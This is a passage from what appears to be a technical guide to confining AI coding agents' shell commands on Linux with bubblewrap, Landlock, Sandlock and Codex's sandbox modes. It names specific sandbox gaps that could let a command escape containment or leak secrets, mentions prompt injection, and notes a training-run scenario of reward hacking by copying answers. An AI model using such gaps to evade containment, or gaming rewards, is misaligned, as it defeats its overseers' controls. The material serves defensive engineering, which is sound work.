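bwrap-test .venv/bin/python -m pytest
```

`--unshare-all` gives the command its own process, network, hostname, cgroup and shared-memory (IPC) namespaces. The new network namespace has only a loopback device. Without this option or `--unshare-net`, the command keeps the host's network. The example in the README uses neither, so a sandbox copied from it can contact any address the host can reach.

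`--unshare-all` also creates a user namespace, but skips this step if it isn't possible. The script adds `--unshare-user` because `--disable-userns` requires it. `--disable-userns` stops the command from creating further user namespaces, in which it would hold capabilities again.

`--new-session` separates the command from Alice's terminal. Without it, a hostile program might send input to the terminal, where her shell would execute it outside the sandbox. When bwrap or the program that started it ends, `--die-with-parent` kills everything in the sandbox, including any server that a test left running in the background.

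Unlike a systemd service, the command would inherit the runtime's environment variables, so the script removes them with `--clearenv` and then sets the three that the tests need.

The first filesystem line mounts `/usr` read-only, which provides the system's Python and most libraries. On current distributions, `/bin`, `/lib` and `/lib64` are links into `/usr`, and few programs start without them, so the script recreates the links. `--proc` mounts a `/proc` that lists only the sandbox's processes, and `--dev` provides a few basic devices such as `/dev/null`, but none of the host's disks. `/tmp` is a tmpfs, limited here to one gibibyte so that a runaway test can't fill the memory by writing to it. The project is the only host directory the command can write to.

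The root directory is a writable tmpfs. A command could create `/etc/probe` without an error, and the file would disappear at the end of the run. `--remount-ro /` makes such a write fail, so the agent learns that it isn't allowed. The option affects only the root mount, so `/tmp` and the project stay writable.

bwrap can't switch to a separate account. Its `--uid` option changes the user number that the command sees, but to the host the command is still Alice. If the script mounts her `.ssh` directory by mistake, file permissions won't stop the command from reading her keys. Limits on total memory and process count also have to come from elsewhere, for example from a systemd scope around bwrap.

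### Why the order of the mounts matters

A mount covers everything at its path, including earlier mounts below it. The script first makes the project writable and then places read-only mounts over `.git` and `.venv`. Suppose that someone tidies the script and reverses two of the lines:

```
  --ro-bind "$app/.git" "$app/.git" \
  --bind "$app" "$app" \
```

The writable mount of the project now covers the read-only `.git`, and a test can alter the git hooks again. bwrap reports no error, because both requests are valid. A harmless probe reveals the mistake:

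```
bwrap-test touch .git/probe
```

A write to a read-only mount should fail with "Read-only file system". The agent's settings directory also needs to be mounted read-only. If the directory is missing, `--ro-bind` stops with an error, while `--ro-bind-try` skips it, as systemd does when a path is prefixed with a minus sign.

Later mounts can also hide single files. In *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access to Secrets*, McCanna mounts `/dev/null` over `.env`, `.env.local` and `.env.production`, where many projects keep passwords. He notes that this works only for files whose exact paths he knows in advance. A password in an unlisted file such as `config/local.yml` would stay readable. If a listed file doesn't exist, bwrap has to create an empty one in the real project to mount over.

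Anyone using bwrap on untrusted projects should have version 0.12.0 or later. Earlier versions could create files on the host while setting up a sandbox, and 0.12.0 fixes this by keeping path lookups inside the sandbox (McVittie, 2026, *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*). In late August 2026, Debian's security tracker listed the fix for Debian 13 but still marked Debian 11 and 12 as vulnerable.

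### The whole disk, or only listed directories

Many scripts take a shorter route than listing directories. They mount the host's entire disk read-only and then make the project writable:

```
  --ro-bind / / \
  --dev /dev \
  --proc /proc \
  --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind "$app" "$app" \
```

Almost every program works at once, because it finds its files where it expects them. The cost is that the command can read whatever Alice can read. The two policies compare as follows for the test run:

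| | Whole disk read-only | Only listed directories |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser profiles | readable | absent |
| Other projects and their passwords | readable | absent |
| Passwords inside this project | readable | readable |
| Socket files under `/run` | visible | absent |
| Python installed by a version manager in the home directory | works | needs its own mount |
| Certificates, time zone and host names in `/etc` | work | need their own mounts |
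| Caches in the home directory | readable, but writes fail | absent |
| A secret that Alice saves next month | readable | absent |

The socket files are the most dangerous entry because they again let the command reach the service manager. In the systemd-run example, the separate account protected Alice's own service manager, but under bwrap the command runs as Alice. If the script mounts the whole disk, it needs at least `--tmpfs /run` after the first line.

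Even without network access, a test that can read an SSH key can leak it through its output. It can also copy the key into the project, and Alice may later publish it with a `git push`. Exposing only the directories the test needs, of which there are few, prevents both.

The listed policy breaks some commands because it leaves out files they need. As with systemd-run, a Python interpreter in the home directory needs its own read-only mount. Tests that connect to a local server as `localhost` may fail without `/etc/hosts`, which usually defines that name, but tests that use 127.0.0.1 work. A program that looks up the user's name needs `/etc/passwd`. On Debian, some commands in `/usr/bin` are links into `/etc/alternatives` and fail without it. A missing `/etc/localtime` is harder to notice because programs use universal time instead, and a date test may fail because its times are off by a few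 hours.

Caches pose a different problem, since a tool may need both to read and to write them. bwrap can combine a host directory with temporary storage:

```
  --overlay-src /home/alice/.cache --tmp-overlay /home/alice/.cache \
```

The command can read the existing cache, but its changes go to memory and disappear afterwards. The two options have to come before `--remount-ro /`, and the script must also set `XDG_CACHE_HOME` or the tool's own cache setting, because `HOME` points to `/tmp`. A cache may contain private data, so it is better to mount only the subdirectory a tool needs than all of `.cache`.

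### What developers had to add

Developers who use bwrap for coding agents usually put the whole agent in the sandbox, not just its commands. The agent needs a connection to its model, its login data and a place to save its sessions, so their lists are much longer than the one for pytest.

The script in *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, written for Claude Code, has 31 bind mounts. Besides the system's programs and libraries, it needed certificates, the name server settings, time zone data, terminal descriptions and a copy of Node.js under `/opt`. The developer found these by trial and error. He recommends starting `bash` in the sandbox, running the agent by hand and adding whatever is missing. `strace`, a program that records system calls, shows which files the agent tried to open.

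His script's use of `--file` is worth adopting. It places a copy of the agent's settings file, `.claude.json`, in the sandbox instead of mounting the original, so the agent's changes don't reach the original. But the script also mounts all of `~/.cache` writable, so a hostile command could alter a cached package that another project might later install outside the sandbox. The developer openly accepts some risks, including kernel flaws and the theft of data from the current project.

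McCanna's list is similar but adds Node's version manager in `~/.nvm`. He had previously given Claude Code its own user account, as in the systemd-run example, but abandoned that because he was constantly adjusting file permissions. That is a fair complaint about an interactive agent working across many projects, but for one project, two `setfacl` commands are little work for a second barrier.

*ai-jail* (2026) grew out of a shell script of about 170 lines that its developer had used daily for two months. He wanted separate settings for each project and was tired of editing the script whenever he needed another directory. The tool falls between the two policies. It mounts `/usr`, `/etc` and `/opt` read-only and replaces the home directory with an empty tmpfs. It then restores most of the hidden settings directories, some of them writable, but never `.ssh`, `.aws`, `.gnupg` or the Firefox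 profile.

That is convenient, but in the home directory it works as a list of forbidden names, and such lists have gaps. The developer's named exceptions omit `.netrc` and `.pypirc`, which can contain passwords for servers and package registries. The sandbox also leaves `.cargo` writable, which violates NVIDIA's second mandatory control. Rust keeps programs there that the user later runs outside the sandbox. As described in March 2026, the normal mode also mounts Docker's socket if there is one, and access to that socket is equivalent to root access. The stricter `--lockdown` mode leaves out Docker and all the settings directories, mounts the project read-only and cuts off network access. It is the better starting point, although it prevents pytest from writing to the project.

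### The package installation

For `pip install`, `--share-net` restores the host's network after `--unshare-all` has removed it. A second script, `bwrap-install`, replaces the namespace line and the three project mounts with these:

```
  --unshare-user --unshare-all --share-net --disable-userns \
  --ro-bind /etc/ssl/certs /etc/ssl/certs \
  --ro-bind /etc/hosts /etc/hosts \
  --ro-bind /etc/resolv.conf /etc/resolv.conf \
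  --bind "$app/.venv" "$app/.venv" \
  --ro-bind "$app/requirements.txt" "$app/requirements.txt" \
```

The three `/etc` paths let pip find the registry and verify its certificate on Debian and Ubuntu. Other distributions may keep certificates elsewhere.

bwrap offers nothing between an empty network and the host's full one. A build script can therefore contact any server on the internet, the office network and every service on the machine's own loopback device. This fails NVIDIA's first mandatory control. To meet it, the developer needs a firewall rule or an egress proxy that the command can't bypass.

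As in the systemd-run example, a build script can read only a few files, so it has little to send out. If the whole disk were mounted, the same script could upload Alice's SSH keys. Anthropic's *claude code sandboxing* uses this case to argue for isolating files and network together. The installation can still plant code in `.venv`, so Alice should run programs from that directory only in a sandbox.

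### The dispute over user namespaces

bwrap needs no password because ordinary users can create user namespaces, and that ability is itself a risk. The kernel's code for mounting filesystems and configuring networks used to serve only root. Inside a user namespace, any user can call much of it, and a flaw there may give an ordinary account control of the host. According to Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, attackers have repeatedly exploited kernel flaws this way.

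Until 2021, Debian allowed only root to create user namespaces by default. Gevers (2021) explains in *Linux enabled user namespaces by default* that Debian changed this because more programs could then sandbox untrusted code, and this benefit probably outweighed the added risk from kernel flaws. The feature is still on by default, and Debian calls the setting a trade-off between security risks. Administrators can turn it off by setting `user.max_user_namespaces` to 0, but bwrap then stops working.

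bwrap used to work without user namespaces if an administrator installed it as a setuid program, which runs with root's rights as `sudo` does. But a flaw in bwrap could then let any user become root, and Debian lists three such flaws. Version 0.12.0 removed this mode. *Unprivileged User Namespace*, from the security-focused distribution Kicksecure, explains how to disable user namespaces and also rejects setuid programs as a substitute.

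Since versions 23.10 and 24.04, Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces program by program, using AppArmor, a kernel module that applies a set of rules, called a profile, to each program. An ordinary program can use user namespaces with capabilities only if its profile allows it. bwrap can start any other program in a new user namespace, so allowing bwrap would in effect allow every program. *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* records that Ubuntu therefore planned no profile for bwrap in 24.04, where bwrap fails with its default settings.

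Later versions are easier. OpenAI's documentation for Codex says that Ubuntu's own bubblewrap package should work on 25.04 without further setup. Anthropic gives a quick check for any Ubuntu machine:

```
sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns
```

If the result is 1, the restriction is active and bwrap needs an AppArmor profile. OpenAI advises loading that profile instead of turning off the restriction for the whole machine. AppArmor identifies programs by their path, so a profile for `/usr/bin/bwrap` doesn't cover a copy in another directory. Ubuntu concedes that programs written to bypass the restriction can do so in several ways, but considers imperfect protection better than none.

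Debian's argument is stronger for a machine where an agent runs commands all day, because without user namespaces many developers would run those commands with no sandbox at all. `--disable-userns` also reduces the danger where it is greatest, since bwrap uses user namespaces during setup and then prevents the command from using them. Debian's reasoning doesn't apply to a server that runs no sandboxes, and an administrator loses little by turning user namespaces off there.

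The command's other system calls still go to the host's kernel. bwrap can install a seccomp filter to limit them, but the caller has to supply the filter as a compiled program, and bwrap has no ready-made group like systemd's `@system-service`. The script above has no filter, so the command could exploit a flaw in any system call that an ordinary user may make.

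## Landlock: restrictions a process places on itself

bubblewrap depends on user namespaces, which some administrators forbid. Landlock works without them, because each process restricts only itself. A shell command written by a model won't do that, so an agent needs a launcher, a small program that restricts itself and then turns into the command. Earlier versions of Codex used Landlock.

### From ruleset to running command

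The launcher takes five steps:

1. It creates a ruleset, which names the kinds of action to control, such as reading files or opening TCP connections. The kernel will refuse all actions of those kinds unless a rule allows them. Kinds that the ruleset doesn't name stay unrestricted.
2. It adds rules. A file rule grants rights on one directory and everything beneath it.
3. It sets `no_new_privs`, the kernel flag behind systemd's `NoNewPrivileges=yes`. Without this step, an ordinary user could start a program with root's rights under restrictions that the program doesn't expect.
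4. It applies the ruleset to itself.
5. It executes the command. The command and its children inherit the restrictions permanently.

This launcher for the test run follows the example in Salaün's kernel documentation:

```c
/* landlock-test.c */
#define _GNU_SOURCE
#include <err.h>
#include <fcntl.h>
#include <linux/landlock.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <sys/prctl.h>
#include <sys/syscall.h>
#include <unistd.h>

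#define APP     "/home/alice/work/app"
#define FS(x)   LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_##x
#define NET(x)  LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_##x
#define FILE_RW (FS(READ_FILE) | FS(WRITE_FILE) | FS(TRUNCATE))
#define READ    (FS(EXECUTE) | FS(READ_FILE) | FS(READ_DIR))
#define WRITE   (READ | FILE_RW | FS(MAKE_REG) | FS(MAKE_DIR) | \
                 FS(MAKE_SYM) | FS(REMOVE_FILE) | FS(REMOVE_DIR) | FS(REFER))
#define ALL     (WRITE | FS(MAKE_CHAR) | FS(MAKE_BLOCK) | FS(MAKE_FIFO) | \
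                 FS(MAKE_SOCK) | FS(IOCTL_DEV) | FS(RESOLVE_UNIX))

static void allow(int rules, const char *path, __u64 rights)
{
    struct landlock_path_beneath_attr rule = {
        .allowed_access = rights,
        .parent_fd = open(path, O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
    };
    if (rule.parent_fd < 0 || syscall(SYS_landlock_add_rule, rules,
                                LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &rule, 0))
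        err(125, "%s", path);
    close(rule.parent_fd);
}

int main(int argc, char **argv)
{
    char tmp[] = "/tmp/test-XXXXXX";
    struct landlock_ruleset_attr kinds = {
        .handled_access_fs  = ALL,
        .handled_access_net = NET(BIND_TCP) | NET(CONNECT_TCP) |
                              NET(BIND_UDP) | NET(CONNECT_SEND_UDP),
        .scoped = LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET |
                  LANDLOCK_SCOPE_SIGNAL,
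    };
    int rules = syscall(SYS_landlock_create_ruleset,
                        &kinds, sizeof(kinds), 0);

    if (rules < 0 || !mkdtemp(tmp) || chdir(APP))
        err(125, "setup");
    allow(rules, "/usr", READ);
    allow(rules, APP, READ);
    allow(rules, APP "/src", WRITE);
    allow(rules, APP "/tests", WRITE);
    allow(rules, tmp, WRITE);
    allow(rules, "/dev/null", FILE_RW);

    clearenv();
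    setenv("PATH", "/usr/bin", 1);
    setenv("HOME", tmp, 1);
    setenv("TMPDIR", tmp, 1);

    if (prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0) ||
        syscall(SYS_landlock_restrict_self, rules, 0))
        err(125, "restrict");
    close_range(3, ~0U, 0);
    execvp(argv[1], argv + 1);
    err(127, "%s", argv[1]);
}
```

After compiling it with `cc`, Alice can call it without `sudo`:

```
landlock-test .venv/bin/python -m pytest
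```

The tests can read `/usr` and the project, and write to `src`, `tests` and one temporary directory. An attempt to read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` fails with "Permission denied", although Alice owns the file. The launcher exits with 125 if it fails, or 127 if the command doesn't start. Both differ from pytest's exit code for failed tests, so the agent's runtime can distinguish them.

Landlock can't give the command a private `/tmp` because it doesn't change which directories exist. Instead, the launcher creates a fresh directory and sets `TMPDIR` to its path, which Python uses. Programs that hardcode `/tmp` will fail, and the runtime has to delete the directory after the run.

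### Rules grant rights but can't withdraw them

With bubblewrap, Alice could make the whole project writable and then put a read-only mount over `.git`. Landlock has no equivalent of that read-only mount. Within a ruleset, the kernel allows an action if any rule along the file's path grants it. A write rule for the project would therefore cover `.git/hooks`, and no further rule could exclude it. Adding a second ruleset doesn't solve this, because it too can only list where writing is allowed.

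The launcher therefore grants write access to `src` and `tests` separately. The tests then can't create files at the top level of the project, so pytest, which keeps its cache there, prints a warning and continues. The tests also can't create a missing settings directory for the agent, a case that needed special care with systemd and bubblewrap. This setup satisfies NVIDIA's third mandatory control as long as `src` and `tests` contain no configuration files of their own.

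The kernel blocks a sandboxed process from moving or linking a file into a directory where the process would gain new rights to that file.

### What each kernel version added

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13 and could restrict only files. Its developers number each extension of the interface as an ABI version. The Linux manual page *landlock(7)* matches the first eight versions to kernel releases, and the kernel's own documentation covers the later ones:

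| ABI | Linux | What a process can newly restrict or do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | moving files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | control commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | signals and abstract Unix sockets |
| 7 | 6.15 | choose which refusals the kernel logs |
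| 8 | 7.0 | apply a ruleset to all its threads at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | connections to socket files |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports |

Landlock has serious gaps on older kernels. Before Linux 6.2, a command that couldn't write to a file could still truncate it to zero length, destroying its contents. Before 7.1, Landlock couldn't stop a command from connecting to the service manager's socket, through which it might start an unconfined process. On those kernels, a launcher has to hide the socket files with another mechanism, such as a mount namespace.

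Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* submitted a flag for Linux 7.3 that sets `no_new_privs` only if the kernel accepts the ruleset. The October 2026 documentation also describes ABI 12, which limits the capabilities and namespaces that a process may use. *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the July 2026 proposal, notes that security advisories for this year's kernel flaws recommended turning off user namespaces for ordinary users. With the new rules, a launcher can deny user namespaces to one command and leave them available to bubblewrap.

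Distributions sometimes add newer features to older kernels, so programs should query the kernel's ABI version and not rely on the release number. How a program should handle a missing feature depends on its purpose. Salaün recommends best effort, in which the program drops the unsupported restrictions and applies the rest. That makes sense for a document viewer, which people would otherwise run with no sandbox, but it is the wrong choice for a launcher that is the only barrier around AI-generated commands. The example in the manual page continues without restrictions if Landlock is missing. The launcher above needs ABI 10 and stops with an error on anything older.

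An administrator can check that Landlock is active by looking for "landlock: Up and running" in the kernel log:

```
journalctl -kb -g landlock
```

The project's newsletter, Landlock (2025), advises developers to run their sandboxed programs on Linux 6.15, read the refusals in the audit log and adjust their rules. For this to work, a launcher needs to set the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON` in the call that applies the ruleset, because by default the kernel doesn't log refusals once the launcher has executed another program.

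### What Landlock leaves open

The current documentation lists several file operations that Landlock can't restrict, including reading a file's metadata and changing its permissions, owner or timestamps. A confined command can't read Alice's SSH key, but it can check whether the key exists and how large it is. Because the command runs under her account, it can also change the permissions of her files if it has their paths. Running the command under a separate account, as in the systemd-run example, would prevent that.

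The ruleset also doesn't restrict files that were already open when the launcher applied it. `close_range` closes all of them except the input, output and error streams. If those streams lead to Alice's terminal, the command can insert input into it on systems that allow this, which is the risk that bubblewrap's `--new-session` removes. An agent's runtime avoids this by collecting the output through pipes.

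The network rules are the weakest part, because they ignore addresses. If the tests start a web server on port 8000 and connect to it, a rule that allows the connection also allows connections to port 8000 on every other machine. Similarly, a rule that lets `pip install` use port 443 allows connections to that port on any machine. The TCP rules also cover only plain TCP, not related protocols such as Multipath TCP and SCTP, according to the errata in Salaün's documentation. An empty network namespace closes all these gaps and still lets the tests use a local server.

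A process under Landlock file restrictions can't mount anything, so bubblewrap doesn't work inside a Landlock sandbox. An agent that restricts its whole runtime with Landlock therefore can't start single commands with `bwrap`, but Landlock does work inside a bubblewrap sandbox. Landlock rules also don't carry over between an overlay and the directories beneath it. If bubblewrap combines a cache with temporary storage in an overlay, the Landlock rule must name the combined directory.

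A runtime that restricts itself must also account for all its threads. Before Linux 7.0, a ruleset applied only to the thread that requested it and to that thread's later children, so other threads in the same program kept their full access.

Limits on memory, processor time and system calls have to come from cgroups and seccomp.

### Short commands in a training run

Training an agent produces far more commands than anyone could approve. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B to search and edit files by writing shell commands. For each task, the model receives an instruction and a directory of files. Software runs the model's commands, then scores the printed answer, the changed files or both. The model makes four attempts at each training task, with at most six steps per attempt, and the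 sandbox stops each execution after ten seconds.

Landlock suits this kind of work if it is combined with an empty network namespace, a writable task directory and a timeout. A harness, the software that runs the tasks, can apply these limits in three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The harness copies the task's files into a new directory, so that the four attempts can't affect each other. It then starts a child process in new user, process and network namespaces.
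2. **Restrict.** The child gives itself read access to `/usr`, write access to the task directory and no other file access. This has to follow the creation of the namespaces, because setting up a user namespace involves writing to files in `/proc`, which the ruleset would refuse.
3. **Run.** The child executes the model's command. After ten seconds, the harness kills the first process in the process namespace, and the kernel then kills all the others, including any that the command left in the background. The harness scores the result and deletes the directory.

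On the command line, the standard tools `timeout` and `unshare` can do most of this:

```
timeout --signal=KILL 10 \
  unshare --user --map-current-user --net --pid --fork --kill-child \
  landlock-task /srv/tasks/0042 sh -c "$command"
```

Here `landlock-task` stands for a variant of the launcher that takes the writable directory as its first argument. This arrangement requires user namespaces, which Landlock alone does not. Where an administrator forbids user namespaces, the TCP and UDP rules are the next best barrier.

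This policy is simpler than the one for Alice's project because the task directory is a disposable copy with no git hooks to protect. The reference solution and the scoring program must still be outside every directory the ruleset grants access to. Otherwise the model could earn its reward by copying the answer, and training would reinforce that behaviour.

### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

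Landlock's rules are fixed before a command starts, but some decisions depend on what the command does. For example, it isn't clear whether a connection leads to the package registry until the command requests an address. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that adds a supervisor process to Landlock. The supervisor sits outside the sandbox and makes these decisions while the command is running. Sandlock needs no administrator rights, container image or user namespace.

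Sandlock has the kernel enforce every rule that can be set in advance. Landlock restricts which directories a process can read or write, which TCP ports it can use, and its use of signals and abstract sockets. A seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. The filter pauses a small group of other calls and notifies the supervisor, which decides whether to allow them. These include connections to named hosts and, depending on the policy, starting new programs. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation. It won't start on a kernel with a Landlock ABI version below 6.

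The supervisor resolves each permitted hostname once, at the start, and allows connections only to the addresses it found. A command can't get around the allowlist by changing where a name points, but it can still reach other sites at the same address. For finer control, Sandlock can send web requests through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path. This works for encrypted connections only if the command trusts the sandbox's certificate authority.

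Sandlock also limits memory and the number of processes without cgroups, by counting the relevant system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy code but recommend cgroups for code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

### Why a checked argument can change

Salaün warns in his documentation that a sandbox manager outside the kernel can introduce race conditions. For example, to open a connection, a program gives the kernel the location in its memory where the destination is stored. Suppose the manager reads this location, finds the registry's address and approves the call. The kernel then reads the same location again. If another thread of the program has replaced the address in the meantime, the kernel connects to a destination the manager hasn't checked.

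For connections, Sandlock avoids the second reading. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself through a duplicate of the program's socket. The program's original call never resumes, so later changes to the address in the program's memory have no effect.

The supervisor can't start a new program on the command's behalf in the same way. If a policy needs to inspect a program's arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could alter the memory holding them. It keeps those threads and processes frozen while it reads the arguments and lets the call continue. If the machine's security settings forbid freezing, Sandlock blocks the program from starting. Sandlock leaves file paths to Landlock, which checks them inside the kernel.

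Developers can write a Python or Rust function that uses these inspected arguments to tighten the limits during a run. For example, the function can withdraw network access as soon as a certain program starts. Wang and Zheng caution that such a match is only a signal. A hostile command can rename `curl` or do the same work with other code, so the protection has to come from the limits.

### Captured writes

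Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes. The supervisor redirects writes to a separate directory, leaving the original files unchanged, and the command sees the original files combined with its own changes. After the run, the caller can commit the changes to the real directory, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry run shows what a command would change.

This is called copy-on-write. Bubblewrap's temporary overlay works the same way, but it loses the changes at the end, while Sandlock can still apply them. Capturing writes also gets around Landlock's inability to protect `.git` inside a writable project. If a test alters a git hook, the change goes into the separate directory and disappears when the caller discards that directory.

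Another version uses BranchFS, a filesystem made for this purpose, which can also cap a command's disk use. Neither version can undo what a command has sent over the network.

### Different rights for installation and tests

Alice's installation and tests need different access. Wang and Zheng discuss this problem for `npm install`, and one of their solutions is to keep a single sandbox and remove network access when the test program starts.

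That is weaker than it looks. Landlock can only tighten a running sandbox, so a sandbox in which the tests will read the source code must allow this from the beginning. The build scripts would then have both the source code and a network connection during the installation. Two sandboxes, one after the other, avoid this:

| | Installation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | `requirements.txt`, `.venv`, system files | the project, `.venv`, system files |
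| Can write | `.venv`, its own temporary directory | the project, its own temporary directory |
| Can contact | the package registry | nothing |
| Captured writes | commit after a check | discard |

Code from a hostile package runs again during the tests, when it can read the source but has no network access. It could still hide a copy of the source in `.venv` and send it out during the next installation. Discarding any changes made during the tests prevents this, and so does making `.venv` read-only while they run. The installation and test sandboxes need separate temporary directories for the same reason.

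Some tests are meant to update files, such as stored examples of correct output. Alice can keep those changes for inspection and commit only the files she expected to change.

Sandlock can also run stages side by side and connect them with pipes. Wang and Zheng propose this as a defence against prompt injection. One stage reads untrusted web pages without a network connection, and another has the connection but no private files. The kernel enforces this division of rights but doesn't check what passes through the pipe, so a compromised stage can still send misleading text to the next one. The developer also has to choose a sensible division.

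### Measurements by the developers

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one workstation with a six-core AMD processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Starting the trivial command `/bin/echo` in Sandlock took about 5 milliseconds longer than without it. Docker, the widely used container tool, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock in total. Their comparison of tools gives these approximate startup times:

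| Tool | Startup time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap and the similar Firejail | 30 ms |
| Firecracker, which runs microVMs | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without root | 300 ms |

The paper describes startup measurements only for Sandlock and for Docker with root, so the other figures are best treated as rough. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend about 9 seconds of each minute waiting for containers to start at 300 milliseconds each, but less than 0.2 seconds waiting for Sandlock. For a test suite that takes several minutes, the difference hardly matters.

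In a test of overhead during a run, Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled about 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock's default fixed rules and 75,500 without a sandbox. For reads, the rates were 74,200 with Sandlock and 73,900 without. Redis in Docker ran at about 76% of its speed without a sandbox.

The supervisor is slower than the kernel rules. When it handled the traffic, a small message and its reply took a median of 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without a sandbox. The extra 35 microseconds are negligible for a package download or a call to a language model, which take thousands of times longer. The default version sends file operations through the supervisor, and an installation may create thousands of files, but the paper gives no figure for captured writes.

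The developers ran ten security checks, and Sandlock passed all of them. It refused reads and writes outside the permitted directories, blocked a connection to an unlisted host, prevented one stage from accessing another's private data, and enforced its limits on processes and memory. Permitted reads, writes and connections worked. These results show that the rules work in ordinary cases. But the developers were testing their own tool, and ten prepared checks are not an adversarial test, in which someone searches for a way out.

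The supervisor is a fairly complex program that runs outside the sandbox and processes requests from hostile code, so a flaw in it could endanger everything Alice's account can reach. Wang and Zheng assume that the supervisor and the host's kernel are sound. They recommend a microVM for hostile workloads from several customers on one machine.

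## OpenAI's Codex: sandbox modes and permission to leave them

With systemd-run, bubblewrap and Landlock, Alice has to write the policy herself and make sure every command runs under it. OpenAI's Codex comes with a policy and runs every command the model generates in a sandbox. OpenAI says every program the command starts, such as git or a compiler, stays inside the same limits.

Codex has two separate controls. The sandbox mode determines what a command can write and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex may ask to run a command outside those limits. A user can combine a strict sandbox with frequent requests to leave it, or with none.

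### Three modes

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three sandbox modes:

| Mode | Can write | Network |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | nothing | off |
| `workspace-write` | the project and temporary directories, except some protected subdirectories | off, unless the user turns it on |
| `danger-full-access` | whatever the user's account can write | on |

By default, Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control and `read-only` for others. It may also start in `read-only` mode until the user has marked the directory as trusted.

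The modes restrict writing much more than reading. In `workspace-write`, a test can read Alice's SSH keys and her other projects, as it could under the bubblewrap policy that mounts the whole disk. The temporary directories include the host's `/tmp`, so a command can also change files that her other programs keep there.

Newer versions offer permission profiles, which set read, write and deny rules for each path. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, which correspond to the old modes. A custom profile can hide passwords inside the project. In April 2026 the rule looked like this:

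```
[permissions.workspace.filesystem.":project_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "none"
```

Codex searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox, then masks each one. Alice doesn't have to list exact paths, but the pattern doesn't match a file named `.env.local`. A profile can also deny whole directories, and should deny `~/.ssh`.

Full access is reasonable in one case, when Codex runs inside a container and bubblewrap can't create the namespaces it needs. OpenAI then suggests letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex without its own sandbox. It warns that a malicious project can still send out anything in the container, including Codex login credentials.

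### When Codex asks

Under the usual approval policy, `on-request`, Codex runs commands in the sandbox and asks for approval when one needs more than the sandbox allows. The model decides whether to ask, according to NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.15.0*, which covers the 2025 version that introduced this policy.

Under `never`, Codex doesn't ask the user for approval. A command that exceeds the limits fails, and the model has to find another way to do the task. Combining `never` with `workspace-write` is stricter than the default, because the user can't approve exceptions. Combining it with full access removes every restriction. A `granular` policy lets some kinds of request through to the user and rejects others automatically.

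Under a fourth policy, `untrusted`, Codex asked for approval before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the policy in version 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026, and that a session configured with it now stops with an error. Anyone who relied on it to review ordinary edits has to write rules for particular commands instead.

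### From the model's command to a running process

Suppose that the model asks to run `.venv/bin/python -m pytest` in `workspace-write` mode. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the documentation for the helper program that builds the sandbox on Linux, sets out the steps:

1. Codex works out the policy and passes it to the helper together with the command.
2. The helper looks for an installed `bwrap`. It ignores any copy in the current directory, since a hostile project could contain a fake one. If it finds none, it uses a copy built into Codex.
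3. bwrap mounts the whole disk read-only.
4. It mounts the project and the temporary directories again, this time writable.
5. It makes the protected subdirectories, such as `.git`, read-only again.
6. The command gets its own user and process namespaces, and an empty network namespace if the network is off.
7. The helper sets `no_new_privs`, installs a seccomp filter against networking and starts pytest.

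For Alice's project, the bwrap arguments would look roughly like this:

```
--ro-bind / /
--bind /tmp /tmp
--bind /home/alice/work/app /home/alice/work/app
--ro-bind /home/alice/work/app/.git   /home/alice/work/app/.git
--ro-bind /home/alice/work/app/.codex /home/alice/work/app/.codex
--unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net
--proc /proc
```

The filter has to come last, because bwrap itself needs a socket to set up the loopback device.

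Two fixes are good reasons to use a recent version of Codex. Vaughan reports that, before version 0.150.0, the Linux sandbox allowed access to paths whose permissions Codex couldn't determine, and that it now blocks them. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another fix, in version 0.170.0 (November 2026), for permission changes and child threads that lost existing sandbox restrictions.

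### How a seccomp filter blocks the network

A program normally opens a connection with two system calls. `socket` creates an endpoint, and `connect` links it to a destination. The kernel runs the seccomp filter on each call's number and arguments before carrying out the call.

The first argument of `socket` is a number for the kind of address. On Linux, 1 means a local socket, 2 means IPv4 and 10 means IPv6. A simplified network filter could follow these rules:

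```
socket, first argument not 1  ->  fail with "Operation not permitted"
connect                       ->  fail with "Operation not permitted"
any other call                ->  allow
```

A program passes the destination address to `connect` as a pointer, and a seccomp filter can't read the memory it points to. The filter can therefore block connections to every destination, but it can't allow only those to the package registry. A complete filter also has to cover the other system calls that can create or use a socket.

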